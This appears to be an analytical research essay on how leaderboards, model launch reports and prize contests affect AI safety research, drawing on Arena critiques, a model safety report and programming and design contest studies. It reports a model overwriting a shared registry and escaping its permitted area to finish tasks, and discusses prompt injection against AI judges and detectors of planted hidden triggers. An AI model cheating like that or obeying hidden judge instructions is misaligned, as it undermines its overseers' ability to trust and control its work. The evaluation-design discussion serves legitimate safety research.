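Most of Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, and when versions differ, some of the gain from choosing the best is real. Users benefit if the company releases that version, but Singh and colleagues point out that the model on the leaderboard didn't have to match the one the company offered to the public.

The Arena's operators disputed the paper's figures and analysis. They said that any developer was welcome to submit more models for testing, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, which also helps developers find faults before release, but it doesn't address the missing information. If the Arena rated a model only on votes collected after the developer chose it, luck in the earlier votes would no longer inflate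 its score. Otherwise, readers need to know how many versions the developer tried.

Private testing also gives developers more of the Arena's questions to learn from. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned a month earlier that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Singh and colleagues tested the idea by training models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks.

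The critique has presentation problems of its own. Its abstract describes that increase as a relative gain of "up to 112%", which sounds larger than 26 percentage points. The paper says in one place that testing ten versions raises the expected best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation. Eight of the 13 people who wrote it worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, as they acknowledge. None of this undermines the experiment with identical copies, which is the paper's strongest evidence.

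### Safety scores in a launch report

A company promoting a new model can choose from dozens of scores. In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. The abstract of the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from one safety test. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate "among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier", and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A model is on that frontier if every model in the comparison that beats it on one of these measures does worse on the other.

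This claim is true but weaker than it sounds, because a model that refused every request would also be on the frontier and come first. Readers therefore need the second figure to judge the first. Reflection AI gives both, and also reports that Beam refused only 2.3% of a large sample of ordinary requests, about the same share as its rivals.

Reflection also created the test. The company wrote the policy that defines a harmful request, used the test to check Beam throughout safety training, and rewarded the model during training under a similar scoring rule. Its rivals had no chance to prepare for that rule. Beam may well be better at refusing harmful requests, but this test alone can't establish that.

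The body of the report includes comparisons in which Beam did less well.

| What Reflection measured | Beam's result | Beam's place | In the abstract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or redirecting harmful requests in conversation | 88.9% | 1st of 13 | yes |
| Going along with a harmful user while working as an agent (lower is better) | 14.5% | 6th of 13 | no |
| Obeying hidden instructions, first test (lower is better) | 3.1% | 8th of 11 | no |
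| Obeying hidden instructions, second test (lower is better) | 3.6% | 6th of 11 | no |

The places in this table come from ranking the scores that Reflection published. Since Reflection describes Beam as built for coding and agent work, the lower three rows are arguably more relevant to its customers than the first. The average in the first row also hides differences between the 15 kinds of harm in the test. Beam did worst on biological weapons, where it refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests, compared with 87.4% for Meta's Muse Glimmer.

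Reflection is fairly candid about these results once the reader reaches them. It says that Beam is "not the lowest" on prompt injection, that the test used one fixed attack, and that the figures don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. It also shows that a short warning in the developer's instructions cut the two rates to 0.3% and zero, and reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker, given up to 200 attempts, could get past Beam's safeguards in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry.

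Some of the other results come from very small samples. In Gray Swan's test for cheating, Beam overwrote a shared software registry in three of five runs when that was the only way to finish its task. It broke out of its permitted area in four of five runs when it couldn't otherwise complete a hacking exercise. In several other scenarios, it never cheated in five runs of each. Those results are weak evidence of good behaviour, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not cheating in five runs.

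In the report's overall verdict, Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines "Limited" as adding no material danger compared with similar open-weight models. If those models were already dangerous, Beam could be just as dangerous and still receive the rating.

The report also presents contests as evidence of safety. Under the heading of outside assurance, Reflection says that Beam is taking part in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Black contest, which Reflection co-sponsors, but gives no result. Entering a model in a public contest shows some willingness to have people find its faults, but doesn't show how many they will find. Gray Swan also supplied some of the data for Beam's safety training, so its tests are less independent of that training than the heading suggests.

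One report can't show whether rankings cause companies to present results this way, because a company would want to advertise its best score even without a ranking. Researchers could test this by collecting many launch reports and working out the model's place on every safety comparison in each one. If companies pick their most flattering results for the abstract, models should consistently place higher in the comparisons there than in those in the body. If rankings make the problem worse, that gap should widen after a prominent ranking opens, especially for the behaviour it ranks. Researchers could use Gray Swan's new tracker to check whether it does.

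## Which rules make a competition produce better research?

A sponsor can choose rules that make a lucky result less likely to win, though it can't stop an entrant from advertising one. The best evidence on such rules comes from programming and logo design contests, which last from 75 minutes to two weeks and have clearer goals than most AI safety problems. So the evidence is a better guide to which way a rule pushes people than to how much it would affect safety researchers.

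### Prize or grant?

Prize entrants carry risks that a grant would remove. Wildeford (2022), in *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk*, worries that people lack the savings to work unpaid, that judges may not value a good entry as its author expected, and that sponsors often think they have explained what they want when they haven't. Wildeford advises sponsors to calculate what an average entrant will earn, give promising teams start-up money, and add milestones and small awards so that fewer people leave with nothing.

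A commenter under *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* supplied figures for such a calculation, guessing that each of 143 entries to Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prize took 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. That adds up to about two years of full-time work. For the average entrant to earn $50 an hour, the prizes would have to total about $193,000.

Other readers thought two years of work was reasonable for so many different perspectives. One disagreed with the advice to explain the criteria carefully and wanted them as vague as possible, because people compromise their most interesting ideas to fit a sponsor's rules. Vague criteria make sense when a sponsor is looking for problems it hasn't thought of, but they would waste people's time if it wants a particular method.

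The Rethink Priorities analysis gave only mild support to a very large alignment prize, and only if its organizers ran it especially well. Its middle estimate was that the prize would add 175,000 hours of work, about 5% of the 3.1 million hours that its researcher thought people had already spent on AI safety. The researcher suggested that high salaries might be a better use of the money. At $200,000 a year, $100 million would pay for a million hours of work, nearly six times the middle estimate for the prize.

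But a sponsor pays salaries whether or not anyone succeeds, and pays a prize only if someone wins. If a $100 million prize had a 10% chance of being won, its expected cost would be $10 million, or $57 per hour of research, compared with $100 per hour for salaries. The expected cost is therefore lowest when the prize is least likely to be won. The researcher warned that a failed prize could also damage the field's reputation and make recruitment harder.

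The researcher proposed three checks to avoid a bad prize question. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended entrants should respond well to it in a survey, and a sceptic should try to find faults in it. These checks would prevent embarrassing mistakes but would also exclude most neglected problems, since a question that nearly everyone accepts is probably one people already work on. A colleague objected that the prize would mostly redirect existing alignment researchers unless it attracted outsiders, and that the people who most need the money may not be the best researchers.

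### How many people should compete?

More entrants give a sponsor more chances of an excellent result, but each entrant is less likely to win and may not try as hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software.

In TopCoder's regular contests, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site divided them into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against each other. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, because some people signed up but didn't come. The absentees didn't know the problems or their rivals in advance, so the differences in room size were close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the competitors' skill ratings. Their data cover 645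 problems and 9,661 contests within rooms.

Each extra competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6% of the typical average of 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

The results depended on how uncertain the problem was. About half of the problems each belonged to a single area of programming and had a fairly standard solution. One of them, about stacking playing cards over the edge of a table, drew 264 submissions, of which 82% were correct. The other problems combined several areas. For one about basketball strategy, only 47 of the 338 people who read it solved it.

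| Effect of one more competitor | Problems from one area | Problems combining areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

Extra rivals therefore made the best result worse on routine problems and may have improved it on uncertain ones. Judging by the published standard errors, the 2.2-point gain could be due to chance, but the 7.7-point difference between routine and uncertain problems probably isn't. Boudreau and colleagues also inferred effort from scores rather than observing it. Their results can't show how much more or less effort people would put into a two-month contest with 200 entrants.

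Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 755 programming contests and found that most people did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* suggests that the most skilled improve because a larger field probably contains a better top rival, so they have to work harder to win.

This is a reason to open contests on uncertain safety problems to everyone. But extra entrants help only if they try different approaches. ARC received 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, and the prizewinners followed just six approaches. Judging 197 entries at 1.4 hours each would take about 276 hours. A sponsor might learn more from 50 people in several disciplines than from 200 who have all studied the same worked examples.

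### One winner or several?

A single large prize encourages people to take risks, because coming third with a safe idea earns nothing. In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) tested this with 184 people in Mexico, who had 54 hours to design software to help small clinics and laboratories get medical equipment. They randomly assigned entrants to compete for either one prize of $15,000 or ten prizes, from $6,000 down to $600, that added up to the same amount.

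Judges ranked entries competing for a single prize almost 25% higher for novelty than entries competing for several prizes. Overall quality showed no clear difference, and about a third of the people in each group submitted an entry. The novelty result comes from only 42 entries and is only just statistically significant, so it may not recur. Most participants, including the winner of the $15,000 single prize, said they would have preferred several prizes.

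A single prize may also discourage people from entering again. Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann report in *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes* that 65% of contributors in their data on online innovation contests didn't come back more than twice. *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives* describes an experiment in which people entered two contests in a row, with either one winner or the same money shared among the top 20. The single prize produced more novel ideas in one contest, but people who won nothing put less effort into the next and had less innovative ideas.

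AI safety is a small field, so a sponsor who discourages 50 losing entrants may have few people to replace them. Several prizes are therefore probably better for a series of contests. A single prize makes more sense for a one-off contest that needs an unusual idea.

### Feedback and hidden tests

Feedback during a contest can improve later entries, but it can also reduce participation by showing some people that they are unlikely to win. Gross (2017), in *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, found both effects in 4,294 logo design contests. In simulations based on the same data, feedback increased the total number of high-quality designs.

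*Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* compared accurate daily feedback with random feedback and no feedback in six logo contests that each lasted a week. Accurate feedback was associated with higher average quality and with more participation, and the participation result contradicts Gross. Six contests are too few to settle the disagreement. A safety researcher may need weeks to act on a comment, while a designer can do so within an hour, so feedback at one or two fixed points is probably more useful for safety research than a daily score. The Inverse Scaling Prize, for instance, had two rounds.

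Judges' comments take time to write, which limits how much entrants can learn from them. But entrants can query an automatic score thousands of times, so a sponsor should either restrict what the score reveals, as the Ladder does, or decide the winner on a hidden test. Outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes unless the sponsor publishes it after the contest, and the sponsor must then build a new test for the next one.

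TopCoder also rewarded competitors for finding faults in each other's programs. After the programming phase, they had 15 minutes to read their rivals' code and submit an input that they thought would break it. If the challenge succeeded, the challenger gained 50 points and the rival lost all their points for that problem. If it failed, the challenger lost 25 points. Ignoring the rival's loss, a challenge was worth making if it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. TopCoder then added each successful input to the tests for everybody else.

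Safety contests could use the same rule for detectors of deceptive behaviour, with entrants building models to fool each other's detectors. This would make the test harder without requiring the sponsor to anticipate every weakness. But entrants might then spend their time on superficial tricks against rivals, so the sponsor would have to define which attacks count.

### Paying people to share partial results

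Competitors have little reason to share a half-finished method or warn others about a dead end. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided entrants publish them.

*'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested early sharing with TopCoder programmers, who had two weeks to write faster and more accurate software for analysing genetic sequences. In one group, everyone's code stayed secret. In another, the rest of the group could see every submission immediately, and half the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

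| | Secret code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 46 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours reported | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 100 |

Sharing code reduced effort and variety, but the group that shared produced the best program. There was only one group of each kind, so a single exceptional programmer could account for the difference in the best score. The evidence that sharing changed how people worked is more convincing, because most of those who shared improved together and converged on similar methods.

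Boudreau and Lakhani's results suggest that early sharing works best when people need to refine a good approach that already exists. When nobody knows what will work, secrecy keeps entrants trying more approaches. Many alignment problems are like this, so a sponsor could keep entries secret in the first round, publish them all, and then pay for improvements. Boudreau and Lakhani used a similar schedule for a third group, whose code stayed secret for a week before everyone could see it.

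### Who enters, and what the judges know

An open call finds people the sponsor has never heard of, but some researchers don't want to risk failing in public. A commenter on Wildeford's notes worried less about losing than about embarrassing themselves by publishing something poor, and the only contest they had entered kept entries private. Nomination removes that risk and saves the researcher the work of applying. Harms, for example, looks for corrigibility research to reward without asking for applications. But nominators can suggest only work they have come across, which favours well-connected people. A sponsor could accept both nominations and entries, and publish how many winners came from each.

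Concealing names from judges should help unknown entrants, and Cambridge Digital Minds will do this for its Inter-AI Morality Prize. It works less well in a small field, where a judge may recognise whose argument it is. It also hides information that judges need when deciding who can carry out a plan. Sponsors could therefore conceal names when they reward finished work and reveal them when they award follow-on funding. A sponsor could test whether names affect scores by showing them to a random half of the judges and comparing the results.

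### Promising to pay again

People are more likely to start a long project if they trust that the prize will still exist when they finish. Researchers never had that assurance with the AI Alignment Prize, and they can't yet have it with Harms's corrigibility fund. Delaney recommends putting the money in a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. But a sponsor who commits to one topic for ten years may be paying for obsolete work by the end. The Rethink Priorities researcher considered contests that repeat every six months or so, with new questions as priorities change.

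The "rolling hindsight" prize, which a reader proposed under Delaney's essay, commits the money without fixing a topic. Ten juries would judge each year's work, meeting from one to ten years after it was done. If the scheme started with work done in 2027, the number of awards per year would rise from one in 2028 to ten in 2037, then fall back to one in 2046, when the $1 billion would run out. Early juries could reward work while the researchers still needed money, and later juries could correct those decisions after seeing which work had lasted.

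The reader thought everything depended on choosing good jurors and persuading them to explain their standards. A researcher in 2027 can't study the preferences of a juror the sponsor will appoint in 2037. The reader suggested choosing jurors who are famous or have published their views, but that would favour established opinions.

The delay also makes the money less attractive. Ten equal annual payments would be worth only about 36% of their face value to a researcher who values money 20% less for each year of waiting, even if every payment were certain. Delaney sees delay as an advantage, because a funder with high investment returns could more than double the money before paying it out. Another reader replied that this helps only if the funder earns higher returns than the researchers could, because otherwise the researchers lose as much by waiting as the funder gains.

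### Entries written by AI

An entrant who has an AI model draft a proposal saves hours, but the judges still have to read it. At the commenter's estimate of 1.4 hours each, judging the 143 entries to the Cause Exploration Prize took about 200 hours. As a hypothetical example, if AI cut the writing time from 27 hours to three and the number of entries rose to 1,000, judging would take 1,400 hours, or more than eight months of one person's time. Sponsors seem to publish little about how many of their entries AI wrote.

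Sponsors already have rules that limit the flood of submissions, though they adopted some for other reasons. OpenAI allowed each team one submission in its Kaggle contest. Gray Swan banned automated tools from its 2025 attack contest. ARC allows AI-written code in its White-Box Estimation Challenge but is less interested in rewarding code that nobody can decipher.

ARC's approach is probably the best of these for research contests. Sponsors can't reliably enforce a ban on AI-written text, and a ban would exclude good research done with AI's help. A rule that entrants must be able to explain their method targets the actual problem, which is people submitting work they don't understand. For example, judges could question each finalist for 20 minutes about why the method works and when it would fail. With ten finalists, that would take a judge just over three hours.

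AI can also help with judging. Delaney points out that a sponsor who pays later may have more advanced AI to evaluate the work, which would save experts' time. Current models could already check that code runs, find duplicates and compare proposals with known objections. This last check would have been useful in ARC's 2022 contest, where about 90% of the entries fell into families that ARC could answer with a standard counterexample.

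But AI judges shouldn't make the final decision on their own. Entrants with access to the same model can revise an entry hundreds of times until it scores well. Entrants could also hide instructions to the judge in their text, a form of prompt injection. The choice of judge matters too, since the AI scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared gave the same set of answers average unsafe scores ranging from about 12% to 97%.

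A sponsor could have people read a random sample of the entries that an AI judge rejects. This would catch a judge that makes frequent mistakes, but it would probably miss a single brilliant, unusual proposal. If the AI rejects 850 of 1,000 entries, and people read 100 of those and find nothing good, up to about 3% of the rejected entries, or 25 of them, could still be good.

### Rules for benchmarks

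Organisers can publish a benchmark's capabilities correlation beside its ranking with little extra work if the models already have scores on ability tests, but they need enough models for a reliable estimate. With only 20 models, as in Gray Swan's cheating ranking, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere from about -45% to 45%. Organisers should therefore publish the uncertainty as well.

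Yu and colleagues recommend that the designers of every safety benchmark state which risks it leaves out and what they assume about how people will use the model. For a test of whether models resist harmful requests, the designers could state, for instance, that it doesn't cover manipulation spread over several messages. Yu and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders submit new failures, crediting the people who find them, and adding confirmed failures to numbered versions of the test. Like TopCoder's challenges, this would expand the test beyond what its designers thought of. But scores from different versions wouldn't be comparable unless the organisers reran the older models on the new version.

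Organisers also need a rule for retiring a saturated test, meaning one on which the leading models all score close to the maximum. If two models score 97% and 98% on 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points, so their order means very little. Organisers could announce in advance that they will stop ranking models once the top five are within the margin of error of each other.

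Before retiring the test, the organisers should write some new questions by the same procedure. If scores are sharply lower on the new questions, the models may have learned the old ones without becoming safer. If scores are similar, the organisers can drop the ranking but keep testing new models, since a later model could lose a safety property that earlier ones had.

### Two ways to spend $100,000

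Suppose a sponsor has $100,000 and wants a method for detecting hidden behaviour in AI models. The sponsor could build 40 test models, plant triggers in half of them, publish all 40 along with a list of which ones have triggers, and give one prize to the detector that classifies the most models correctly.

Alternatively, the sponsor could run the contest in stages. Entrants would first submit short outlines, and the eight best would each get $3,000 to develop their method. These finalists would practise on ten of the 40 models, and the sponsor would test their methods on the other 30. Outside researchers would then try to reproduce the top two methods on their own models. The best detector would win $30,000, half of it only if the replication succeeded. Another $10,000 would go to the finalist who built the models that best exposed weaknesses in rivals' detectors.

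The comparison below uses invented figures. It assumes 60 entrants in both versions and values staff time at $100 an hour.

| | Single prize, public test | Stages, hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test models | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Judging and checking | $2,000 (20 hours) | $13,000 (130 hours) |
| Start-up money | none | $24,000 |
| Replication | none | $15,000 (150 hours) |
| Prizes | $90,000 | $40,000 |
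| Complete attempts | 60 | 8 |
| Entrants' average pay | $12.50 an hour | about $41 an hour |

The pay figures are based on estimates of ten hours for an outline and 120 for a complete attempt. Under the single prize, 59 people would work for three weeks and earn nothing, so many who couldn't afford that would stay away. In the staged version, most unsuccessful entrants would lose only ten hours.

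The public test would also exaggerate the winner's quality. If all 60 detectors had a true accuracy of 70%, the luckiest would be expected to score about 87% on the 40 models, even if nobody tuned a detector to the published answers. Luck would still inflate the top score on the hidden test, where the best of eight equally good finalists would be expected to score about 82% on 30 models. The replication on new models would bring the figure back to about 70%.

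But the staged version produces few complete attempts, which is a serious weakness. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of finding a method that works, eight attempts would have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and 60 attempts would have a 95% chance. Even if crowding halved each entrant's chance, 60 attempts would still have a 78% chance. The judges might also fund eight versions of a familiar idea and reject the one unusual outline that would have worked.

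The sponsor could reduce this problem by letting the other 52 entrants take the hidden test without start-up money. Scoring them automatically would cost little, and the replication would still reveal whether the winner had just been lucky. The sponsor could also reserve some of the eight places for approaches that nobody else had proposed. Neither change would show that the method can find behaviour that nobody planted, because the replicators would also plant triggers.
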